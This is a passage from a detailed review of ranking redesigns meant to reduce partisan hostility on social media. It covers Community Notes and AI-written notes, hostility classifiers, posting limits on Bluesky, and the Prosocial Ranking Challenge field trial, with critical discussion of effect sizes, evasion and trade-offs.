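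The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. In one study, 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate, although the algorithm uses no medical information. That is encouraging for bridging as a filter, but these studies did not measure whether readers felt warmer towards the other side.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts by the following March, 7.4% of the total. X published 18.0% of them, more than double the rate for human notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of a single AI writer, found the reverse, with X publishing 13% of the AI writer's notes and 18% of human ones. But raters also rejected fewer of the AI writer's notes (1% against 4%). It tended to submit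 them later, so they collected fewer ratings and were penalised more for it.

AI writing has since become much more common. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Notes team's own AI writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those on display, but took up 22% of volunteers' ratings. It needs fewer ratings because it chooses posts that are likely to earn a note, discards weak drafts, and deletes some notes after as few as three ratings. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes that reached display each day rose by 86%.

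AI and human writers also often cover different posts. Among posts with a note on display in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI. Since February 2026, X has had its Grok model draft some notes and revise them in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

This greatly increases the supply of notes, but the AI writer's builders trained it on past ratings, so it is optimised for what both sides have tended to approve of. It may therefore write more about scams and less about Gaza, because notes about scams succeed four times as often. Meta doesn't accept notes from AI writers, although people may use AI to draft their own. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, also worries in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that AI writers trained on similar data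 would crowd out minority views.

### Other ways to score a post

Hardly anyone rates ordinary posts for helpfulness, so a bridging feed needs other evidence of approval. It could predict from people's behaviour how likely each group is to like a post, then rank posts by the lower of the two figures. Suppose 60% of left-leaning users and 10% of right-leaning users would like one post, while 30% of each group would like another. If the groups are equally large, the first post ranks higher on average approval, by 35% to 30%, but the second ranks higher on the lower figure, by 30% to 10%. Ovadya and Thorburn cite leaked documents showing that Facebook has experimented with similar signals.

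This method assumes that the platform has sorted people into the right groups and that a like means the same thing in both groups. Supporters of rival candidates may like the same debate clip because each side thinks its own candidate won. Data on approval across groups are also sparse because people see few posts from the other side.

A text classifier can score a new post immediately, without data on reactions or users' politics. One ranker in the trial by Stray and colleagues scored posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, using experimental additions to Perspective, a text-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. A variant also subtracted points for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities. But the way a post is written may not predict how both sides will receive it, since a polite, well-reasoned case for closing a mine may still infuriate the miners.

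Language models can address that problem more directly. Another of the rankers used one to predict whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". This assumes that the model is accurate about what each side likes, and that the average supporter's tastes are typical of their party. If the model has learned stereotypes, the ranker could hide a post about farming from Democrats who would have liked it. Platforms can check for this by asking people from both parties about a sample of posts.

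Some evidence suggests that such predictions can work. Supernotes, a research system described in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), drafts several notes and keeps the one that a simulated jury of varied raters is most likely to call helpful. Volunteers rated these notes significantly more helpful than the best human-written ones. The test covered only notes, and people may judge a political argument quite differently from a correction.

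Ovadya and Thorburn also discuss asking users to fill in a feeling thermometer inside the feed and linking the answers to posts they have just seen. This comes closest to the actual goal. But as with tracking return visits, it is hard to tell which posts affected the result.

Of these methods, only the thermometer measures the effect on readers, so field trials such as the one by Stray and colleagues are needed to test whether the others improve relations between opposed groups.

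### Which division to bridge

A bridging ranker can only reward agreement across the divisions it represents, and X's models each place raters and notes on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by giving every rater and note a position on a second. This reduced the error in predicting ratings left out of the training data by 6%, while a third line added almost nothing. They also estimated people's positions on the second line from their ratings of notes on other subjects, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine. The positions helped there too, so the second line reflects more than a note's topic.

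They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, though the second interpretation is less certain. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, they selected those that barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of these notes when raters also agreed along the second line, but only 11.7% when raters were most divided along it.

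Adding the second line to the model wouldn't by itself get more of these notes published, because their helpfulness score is low with or without it. Someone would have to decide whether to require agreement along both lines, which would publish even fewer notes, or accept agreement along either, which would publish more. Some of the notes may also just be worse.

The problem is likely to be worse in countries where politics doesn't follow a left-right pattern. An expert who advised the Oversight Board gave the example of a country with a liberal-conservative divide where volunteers' ratings mostly depend on whether they support a particular football star. The algorithm would then look for agreement between his fans and everyone else. Other experts told the board that a design with several lines is technically possible. Meta says it will test how the algorithm behaves in each new country before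 launching there.

### Bland posts

A bridging ranker could fill a feed with puppy videos, because almost everyone likes puppies. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this risk and note that the videos would raise measured approval across diverse groups without improving political discussion.

A simple remedy is to make political posts compete only with each other. The ranker that queried a language model about both parties replaced posts about political or social issues only with other posts about such issues. This keeps the amount of politics in the feed about the same, so posts about puppies can't displace posts arguing about a mine. A platform can also combine bridging with relevance and quality in the score.

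The remaining political posts could still be rather uncontroversial. A post praising the rescue of trapped miners will usually get more approval across opposed groups than one about who ignored the safety warnings. A bridging feed may also give readers a false picture of public opinion, as it did in the simulated network in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*.

### When one side is right

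An accurate correction can go unshown, however good its evidence, when one side badly wants to believe the false claim. Suppose 15% of that side and 95% of the other find the correction helpful. With an overall mean of 0.2 and no penalty, its helpfulness is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, which is too low for X to show it.

Some real cases look like this. The Oversight Board cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes pending never displayed them. It also cites an analysis of five accounts that spread falsehoods during the 2024 riots in Southport, England. Those accounts published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and one received a note. Disagreement may not have caused all of these failures, since some notes probably had too few ratings.

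Defenders reply that people can find a note helpful even if it embarrasses their side, and that a high threshold keeps out partisan notes that would reduce readers' trust in the system. These are good reasons to keep the threshold, but people still see false posts without notes. Many of the people the board consulted therefore wanted notes to work alongside professional fact-checkers, whose articles volunteers already cite often.

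A post that doesn't win approval across opposed groups only moves down the feed, so the platform doesn't have to decide whether it is true. But people campaigning for an unpopular cause would lose part of their audience. Ovadya and Thorburn take seriously the argument that destructive conflict can drive social change, and the view that bridging to some groups is wrong because they hold human rights in contempt. They answer that engagement ranking also affects who gets heard and rarely faces the same scrutiny. That is true, but it supports examining both systems more than it supports trusting either.

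### Small minorities

Two large groups can disagree about nearly everything and still share a prejudice against a third group. Suppose each large group makes up 48% of users and a minority makes up 4%. If 70% of both large groups approve of a post mocking the minority, and none of the minority does, average approval is still 67%. A system that measures only whether posts appeal to both large groups would score this one highly.

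The Oversight Board regards this as a serious risk for Community Notes, especially where few minority members take part. It mentions some evidence that majorities dominate notes in India, where religion, language, caste and party overlap, but says it is hard to know how far this generalises.

A designer could count the minority as a group of its own and rank posts by the lowest approval in any group. The mocking post would then score zero. But this gives every recognised group a veto, and someone has to choose the groups. A separate rule against hateful content is easier to apply. Meta removes notes that break its general rules, but prejudiced content doesn't always break those rules.

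Small language communities have a different problem, mostly a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of notes overall. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After they adjusted for this difference, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, and only Hindi, of the ten language communities they examined, stayed below the overall rate. More Greek-speaking volunteers would probably help these notes more than a new formula would.

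### Coordinated rating

A small group can suppress a note that is close to the threshold. Suppose 20 honest ratings average 0.6 after the usual adjustments, so the note scores 12 / 29 = 0.41 and appears. If two attackers, one from each side, then rate it zero, the score drops to 12 / 31 = 0.39 and the note is no longer shown. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

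Promoting a bad note takes more patience, because the note needs support from both sides. Attackers can fake this support by rating notes as their opponents would until the model places them on that side, then approving the note they want to promote.

Platforms make such attacks harder by limiting who can rate. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors need an account at least six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and their ratings count only after they have submitted ten. Other users can like or dislike a published note, but this doesn't affect whether it stays up. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had found no coordinated gaming so far, and the board said it couldn't tell whether the safeguards would withstand a large attack. Laprevotte's proposed rule would publish a note only if it would still qualify after one more rating, however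 hostile.

A bridging feed would be harder to protect in one respect, because anyone with an account can like a post and fake accounts are cheap. Engagement rankers already have this weakness. Attackers can use any accounts to exploit an engagement ranker, but to push a post up a bridging feed they would need accounts that the ranker classifies as belonging to each side.

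## Lowering the reach of hostile posts and very active accounts

A platform can also keep its engagement ranker and adjust its output, either by moving hostile posts down the feed or by limiting how much of the feed a few very active accounts can fill. Unlike bridging, neither adjustment requires the platform to know which side a user is on or how each side would receive a post. But someone still has to decide what counts as hostile and how much posting is too much.

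### A classifier built from a social-science scale

Jia and colleagues proposed a way to score hostile posts in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). They took measures that social scientists already used to study antidemocratic attitudes and turned them into something a ranker can optimise. The scale has eight parts:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
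- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- social distance, or not wanting contact with the other side
- judging politically charged facts by which side they favour

A language model labels which of these a post expresses. According to Piccardi and colleagues, the model's labels agree with those of trained human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other.

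The experiment on X first selected political posts, defined broadly to include news and social issues. Each of these posts then got one point for every part of the scale it expressed, and a post with at least four points counted as hostile.

The rule sets a high bar, so it doesn't affect a lot of ordinary rudeness. A post that calls the other party's voters idiots may express only dislike, in which case it scores 1 and keeps its place in the feed. A post would score 4 if, for example, it called those voters traitors, told readers not to befriend them, condemned any deal with their party and urged governors to ignore court rulings that favour it.

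It also weights all eight parts of the scale equally. In an exploratory analysis, only three of them predicted colder feelings towards the other party: dislike of its supporters, opposition to cooperation and biased judgement of facts. A ranker designed only to reduce affective polarisation might give those three more weight, but a new experiment would have to confirm the pattern first.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

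Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested the classifier on 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. All were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed, sent it to a server for scoring and displayed the posts in a new order.

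The researchers ran two ten-day experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. One, with 727 people, moved all hostile posts down the feed, where people could still find them by scrolling far enough. The other, with 529 people, added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The changes began after three days of normal use.

The table shows the differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals. All the ratings run from 0 to 100.

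| Rating | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

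The intervals in the first row almost reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are stronger evidence because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and the ratings inside the feed show the same pattern. The effects didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

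The effects on anger and sadness seem to have been brief. When the researchers surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended, they found no significant differences in emotions. The effect on warmth lasted at least until that survey, but this doesn't show whether it would last a month.

The two experiments had effects of about the same size on warmth, even though they changed people's feeds by very different amounts. At first, hostile posts made up nearly 11% of the posts participants viewed, or about 17 a day for the average person. Demotion cut exposure to them by 91%, which would be about 15 posts a day, while the other experiment raised it by 23%, or about 4 posts. Perhaps a few extra hostile posts do a lot of harm and the next dozen add little. But the margins of error are so wide that the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

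### What demotion cost in engagement

The 2024 preprint of this study reported no significant change in engagement, but the published version reports some changes. According to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts overall, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

A user's like rate, the share of viewed posts that she likes, can rise even when she likes fewer posts. Someone who views 100 posts and likes 5 has a rate of 5%. If she views 85 and likes 4.5 on average, her rate rises to 5.3%, but the platform has 15 fewer posts to place advertisements among.

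The published result removes most of the apparent conflict with the earlier experiment, in which hiding toxic content also reduced the time people spent on the platforms. A company should therefore expect demotion to reduce activity somewhat, at least at first. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether people would be more likely to stay on the platform for years.

### Limiting very active accounts on Bluesky

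On X, the researchers could only rearrange posts that the company's ranker had already chosen. Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds, and Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) compared three such feeds in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky to one of the three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

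The control group had a newest-first feed. Another group had an engagement feed, which took the posts that were most popular across Bluesky and favoured those similar to posts the user had engaged with before. A "diversified extremity" feed started from the same engagement predictions but adjusted the order of political posts in three ways:

- It lowered posts by anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, which describes roughly the most active 1% of users. The count went back to zero each day.
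- It lowered posts that the text-scoring service Perspective rated as probably toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.
- It raised posts that Perspective rated as constructive, meaning specific or well reasoned and free of disrespect.

Published descriptions of this ranker conflict. Kellogg Insight presents it as limiting only the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies too much, and quotes Brady saying his team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". But the paper's supplement gives a formula with separate terms for toxicity, constructiveness and very active accounts, and Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* also lists all three. The ranker therefore scores posts partly on their content, and the experiment can't show how much of its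 effect came from limiting accounts.

The team originally called the ranker "representative diversification". In the published review file, a referee objected that a random selection of posts would be more representative. The team replied that it wanted to represent users rather than posts. If one person posts 50 times and 50 people post once each, half of a random selection of posts will come from that one person. The referee still thought the name was misleading, since the ranker wasn't designed to produce a representative mix of topics or political views, and the team changed the name.

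The adjustment for toxicity can be quite mild. A pilot version multiplied the natural logarithm of a post's likes by

(0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)) / (P(toxic) + P(constructive))

where P is the probability that Perspective gives. A post that was certainly toxic and not at all constructive would have its score multiplied by 0.965, and the opposite kind of post by 1.02. A toxic post with about 1,480 likes would then tie with a constructive one with 1,000. Even so, the toxic share of the top 250 posts fell from 4.3% to 2.8%, slightly below the 2.9% found on Bluesky as a whole. That is a difference of about four posts in 250.

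### What the three feeds showed

The engagement feed contained more outrage and politics than the newest-first feed. Northwestern University reports roughly 37% more of these posts before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably refers to outrage.

Posts from accounts that users didn't follow were consistently more toxic than posts from accounts they did follow (15.8% were toxic at the peak, compared with 10.0%). A platform could therefore reduce toxicity somewhat just by recommending fewer strangers' posts.

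The diversified extremity feed contained less toxic, moral, negative and political content than the engagement feed, both before and after the election. It also contained slightly less constructive content, although it was supposed to promote it. Brady, Doyle and colleagues found two likely reasons. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed outrage, which the engagement feed amplified. The most active accounts also wrote more constructive and more toxic posts than other people, so the limit on accounts removed some careful commentators along with those who were always fighting.

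### What Bluesky users believed about each other

People with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people with the newest-first feed did, especially after the election. The researchers had planned to make participants' own hostility a main outcome, but they replaced it with perceived hostility after a referee warned that about 530 people per group were too few to detect the small effects found in earlier studies. The experiment therefore provides much less evidence about affective polarisation than the one on X does. Exploratory measures of how extreme people's views were on six political issues showed no significant differences between the feeds.

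The results on what people consider acceptable were unexpected. On a scale from −50 to 50, people with the engagement feed rated others' acceptance of toxic political posts about 5 points lower than people with the newest-first feed did. They saw more toxic posts and thought other people approved of them less. Brady suggests that such posts often attract criticism, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. (Northwestern University quotes him describing the error the other way round, but the supplement's figures support Kellogg Insight's version.)

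The diversified extremity feed raised this rating by 3.4 points relative to the engagement feed before the election, and by a similar but statistically insignificant amount afterwards. It made people's beliefs more accurate by leading them to think that others found toxic posts more acceptable. A platform that wants its users to be polite as well as accurate might not want this effect.

Participants on every feed overestimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky, and all these differences are small compared with that error. Even those with the newest-first feed overestimated the share by around 30 percentage points. Replacing the engagement feed with the redesigned one didn't significantly reduce such errors.

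### How much the null result on behaviour rules out

In the main analysis, the engagement feed didn't make people significantly more likely to like, share or write hostile posts. But participants engaged with this content so rarely that the study could have missed even a 50% increase. For most kinds of content, it could rule out only falls of more than about 50% to 70% and rises of more than about 100% to 175%.

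In another set of models in the supplement, people with the engagement feed engaged slightly more with posts about political and social groups (by 0.5 percentage points), but less with negative posts (by 4.4 points) and toxic ones (by 1.6 points). None of this suggests that the feed made its readers more toxic.

After the election, people with the diversified extremity feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did, and both groups logged in about equally often each week. But participants had agreed to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week, so their logins can't show whether users without such an agreement would have gradually stopped using Bluesky. The loss of activity on X is better evidence about that risk.

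The referees also asked about people who dropped out. Among those who used their assigned feed at all, 21.8% dropped out with the newest-first feed, 19.7% with the engagement feed and 17.2% with the redesigned one. These differences weren't statistically significant, and the main results held when the researchers included people who had taken part less.

Another objection, that the study ran many tests, is only partly resolved. The team had argued that it did not need to correct for this because it had predicted the direction of its main results in advance. A referee disagreed, because chance can make a false prediction appear to be confirmed. The team accepted the point in principle and corrected its exploratory tests, but not its main ones. A broad pattern, such as the engagement feed's amplification of several kinds of heated content, is therefore more trustworthy than any single result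 that barely reaches significance.

### Who decides what is hostile

When a platform uses a classifier, researchers or the platform's staff define hostility in advance. The definition used on X has the advantage that people can read and criticise it. But it was designed for American politics, and one of its parts assumes that parties ought to cooperate. In a country where one party is dismantling the courts, refusing to cooperate with that party may be a way to defend democracy.

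A limit on posting avoids most of these arguments because it only requires counting. Someone still has to choose the number, and a limit of five posts a day treats a reporter covering a flood the same as someone insulting strangers. Limiting only political posts might exempt the flood reports, but on Bluesky the political category also included social issues such as the environment. A designer could raise the limit for local news organisations, but that would reopen the question of who deserves special treatment.

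### Mistakes and who bears them

A classifier's flags are wrong more often when hostile posts are rare. Suppose it recognises 90% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If a third of 1,000 political posts are hostile, as in the X experiment, it flags about 300 hostile posts and 67 others, so 18% of its flags are wrong. If only 6% are hostile, about the toxic share that Kellogg Insight gives for Bluesky, it flags 54 hostile posts and 94 others, so 64% of its flags are wrong.

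Real classifiers can also be less accurate than their builders expect. In the Bluesky study, a classifier that identified posts about social groups matched human judgements only 62% of the time, and the team replaced it with a language model that matched them 80% of the time.

Swearing is an obvious source of error. One of the supplement's examples of a toxic post is a delighted, obscene message about someone making graphics software easier to use. The redesigned feed wouldn't have demoted it, because it isn't political, but it could have demoted a similar message about an election result. People who swear among friends, or whose dialect uses words that a classifier treats as insults, could lose reach without being hostile to anyone.

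A classifier can affect the parties unequally without being biased. In the study of political posts on X during the 2024 campaign, Republican posts contained more toxic language, so even a perfect toxicity classifier would have demoted more of them. To look for bias, a platform could ask Democrats and Republicans to label the same posts, then check whether the classifier wrongly flags one party's harmless posts more often. It could do the same for different dialects. The X experiment had similar effects on the attitudes of Democratic and Republican readers, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the classifier treated writers equally.

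### Anger at real injustice

Suppose officials close polling stations in neighbourhoods that vote against them. A resident writes that the party responsible is crooked, that she wants nothing more to do with its supporters, that nobody should make deals with it and that she no longer trusts anyone. Her post expresses four of the attitudes on the scale, so the rule demotes it. A polite post defending the closures may express only one, support for undemocratic practices. It would then score 1 and keep its place.

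This is a serious objection to counting attitudes without considering what provoked them. A designer could make support for undemocratic practices or violence enough on its own to demote a post. The polite defence would then be demoted. Protecting the resident's post is harder, because the classifier would have to determine whether the officials did what she describes.

The Bluesky ranker is gentler in this respect because its formula has no term for outrage. Its toxicity score mainly measures how people express themselves. The supplement's examples of posts that were both constructive and outraged include a call to investigate Florida officials' treatment of migrants. The redesigned feed still contained less outrage than the engagement feed. Some of the missing outrage was presumably about real wrongs, so a fall in readers' anger isn't always an improvement.

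### Evasion

People can get around a posting limit by using more accounts. If the limit is five political posts a day, someone with four accounts can publish 20. Linking accounts by phone number or device would make this harder, but would also affect families who share a computer.

Writers can evade a classifier by learning which wording it misses. They might use sarcasm or split one tirade into two posts that each score 2. The University of Washington's *study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) notes that the team behind the X experiment released its code. Other researchers can build on the code, but a determined writer could also use it to test drafts until one scored 3. The classifier has partly worked if that draft is less hostile, but if it expresses the same contempt in more careful language, the platform will need to keep comparing the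 classifier's labels with people's judgements.

### Demotion and removal

Demoting a post does less damage than removing it when a classifier is wrong, because the author can still link to the post and readers can still find it by scrolling further. Demotion is therefore a better response than removal to posts that are hostile but break no rule, though threats of violence may still need to be removed.

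In practice, though, demoting a post can have nearly the same effect as removing it. The X experiment removed nothing and still cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. An author whose post nobody sees loses most of what she would lose if it were removed, and she is less likely to find out. Platforms could tell authors when they demote a post and explain why, so that authors could appeal, but evaders would also learn from those explanations which wording to avoid.

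## Comparing redesigns in one field trial

The experiments on X and Bluesky each changed one platform's feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose results Stray and colleagues released in March 2026, was the first field trial to compare several redesigned feeds on several platforms. On average, its five feeds slightly reduced affective polarisation and made people's reported experience slightly worse. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X.

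### How the team chose the feeds

Stray and colleagues announced a competition in January 2024, with $60,000 in prizes for rankers that could reorder, remove or add posts on all three platforms. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a panel of academics judged the entries without knowing who had submitted them. The judges considered whether there was a plausible theory of how the ranker would affect people, whether the effect would be desirable and large enough to detect, and whether the program ran fast enough. Entrants also had to avoid changing feeds so much that people would quit the experiment, which probably ruled out some drastic designs.

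Stray and colleagues announced nine finalists in May. Testing a ranker cost about $50,000, and the trial included three entries. The team added two simpler rankers based on Perspective scores, with some funding from Jigsaw.

- **Uprank Bridging** (1,312 people) sorted posts and comments by the average of six Perspective scores, for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** (1,400 people, "Downrank Toxic" for short) used the same average but subtracted points for insults, threats, moral outrage, scapegoating and the like.
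- **Challenging Stereotypes** (1,391 people) replaced the most political fifth of a feed, mainly with posts that a language model judged ideologically surprising, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- **Diverse Approval** (1,433 people) replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find worthwhile.
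- **Add News** (1,444 people) inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the person had been seeing. These made up at most 15% of a day's posts.

The control group of 2,729 people kept each platform's own ranking. The six groups add up to 9,709 people, which includes everyone who kept the extension for at least a week. Stray and colleagues give their sample as 9,386, which leaves out those who hadn't completed the first survey.

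### What the extension did

As in the experiment on X, a browser extension sent people's feeds to a server and displayed the version it returned. The extension handled roughly the first 50 posts, and the ranker had half a second to return a new list. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged after the same delay, so a slower feed can't explain any difference between the groups.

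Every participant kept their usual feed for at least two weeks before the ranking changed. The two Perspective rankers then moved a typical post by about 30% of the list's length, or about 15 places in a list of 50.

These two started on 6 September 2024. The other three started a month later on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. Participants filled in surveys when they joined, in the week before the election on 5 November, and shortly before the inauguration in January. The trial lasted about six months, but the last survey took place little more than four months after the first feeds changed. By the pre-election survey, the three later feeds had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks, which may have made their effects look smaller.

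### Average effects

The index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD (95% confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.051). The average gap between people's feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties was about 40 degrees and narrowed by 1.5 degrees, a change that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants seem to have warmed towards the other side and cooled towards their own by about the same amount, though neither change is significant by itself.

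The experience index fell by 0.038 SD. It combines answers to questions about whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

Stray and colleagues found that the redesigned feeds had no significant average effect on well-being, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy across party lines or knowledge of the news. Social trust, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. On news knowledge, people who weren't Democrats did about 0.15 standard deviations worse with the redesigned feeds, while Democrats did slightly but not significantly better.

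Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X through the extension, so these changes amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X.

The preregistration by Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, listed total time across all three platforms as the main measure of time. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.40 minutes to a gain of 0.03. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the paper's headline about reducing polarisation without sacrificing engagement.

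The average time figures also seem to describe only two of the five feeds. They match the combined results for the two Perspective rankers almost exactly. A simple average of all five feeds would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people on the same date who are equally far from their starting date. It gives most of the control group the starting date of the Perspective rankers, so it has almost nobody to compare with people whose feeds changed a month later. The polarisation figure doesn't have this problem because the survey analysis uses a simpler model.

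### Results for each feed

The table shows each feed's effects compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Feed | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
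| Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Add News and Downrank Toxic significantly reduced polarisation, and the other three feeds did not. The differences between the feeds are well within what chance could produce, so these results don't show that only those two work. If every feed had a true effect of 0.027 SD, each would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, and one or two of the five would typically reach it. The team had planned for groups large enough to detect effects of 0.1 SD, more than twice the largest effect it found.

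For this reason, the trial can't show that Downrank Toxic worked because it penalised toxic posts. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* classifies the evidence for Uprank Bridging as "Emergent", based on a single null result, and suggests that promoting civil posts may not be enough without also demoting hostile ones. That is a reasonable guess, but the two Perspective feeds differ by only 0.027 SD, and the estimate for Uprank Bridging is compatible with a reduction of 0.05 SD.

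Diverse Approval is the closest of the five redesigns to bridging as Ovadya and Thorburn describe it, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. The team hadn't systematically checked its language model's predictions of what each party would like, so the poor result may be due to inaccurate predictions rather than the design itself.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea behind Challenging Stereotypes in a separate experiment. In it, 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that took on a party identity and a position. Compared with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them, the gap was 5.3 degrees smaller among those whose chatbot belonged to the other party but agreed with them. It was 3.1 degrees smaller among those whose chatbot belonged to their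 own party but disagreed with them, mainly because they cooled towards their own party. These effects on the gap had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again at least four weeks later. Participants also found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, which fits the worse experience people reported with Challenging Stereotypes.

### How far to trust the averages

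Before seeing the results, the team committed to averaging across all five feeds. Otherwise, researchers could highlight whichever feeds happened to do best, and the reported effect would tend to be too large. But the average only estimates the effect of this particular set of feeds, which is less than most readers will want to know. A company can't use it to choose which feed to adopt.

The trial also had ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.005. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.002 for experience, which passes, and about 0.02 for polarisation, which doesn't. This correction is probably too strict for polarisation, since most of the feeds were designed to reduce it and earlier experiments pointed the same way. Even so, the evidence that the feeds made people's experience worse is stronger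 than the evidence that they reduced hostility.

Many people dropped out. About 17,000 installed the extension, 5,700 answered the pre-election survey and 3,739 answered the last one. In the final sample, 53% completed either of the later surveys. The new rankings hadn't started in the first week, so they can't have caused people to leave then. Afterwards, the groups completed surveys at almost the same rate, so dropout mostly makes the estimates less precise. Dropout could still hide some of the downsides for users if the people who most disliked a redesigned feed stopped answering, while others left the control group for unrelated reasons.

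The extension worked only on desktop computers, which almost certainly makes the effect on polarisation look smaller than it would be if the feeds changed on every device. It recorded about 8.5 minutes of use a day on the three platforms combined, yet half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The direction of the bias in time spent is unclear, because someone who found X more pleasant on her laptop might have used it less on her phone.

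About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. This matters little for polarisation, where the estimates for Democrats and everyone else were nearly the same. Reported experience, however, worsened mainly among Democrats, so a politically balanced sample would probably show a smaller decline. Total time hardly changed among Democrats but fell by about 0.7 minutes a day among everyone else, so a balanced sample might show a larger drop.

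A few heavy users could also have influenced the averages for time, since daily time on X averaged about three minutes with a standard deviation of about 20 minutes. The margins of error rely on a method that gains precision from the large number of days in the trial. It would be useful to check whether the results hold with margins that treat each person as one unit, as the survey analysis does.

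### Would full deployment do more?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these feeds for everyone. The platform could change feeds on phones too. Less polarised users would share less polarising material with each other. Politicians, journalists and other creators would have a reason to write posts that do well under the new ranking.

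The argument about phones is the most convincing, because participants probably still saw most of their posts in the usual order. But the effect might not grow in proportion to exposure, and the drawbacks in time and experience could grow with it.

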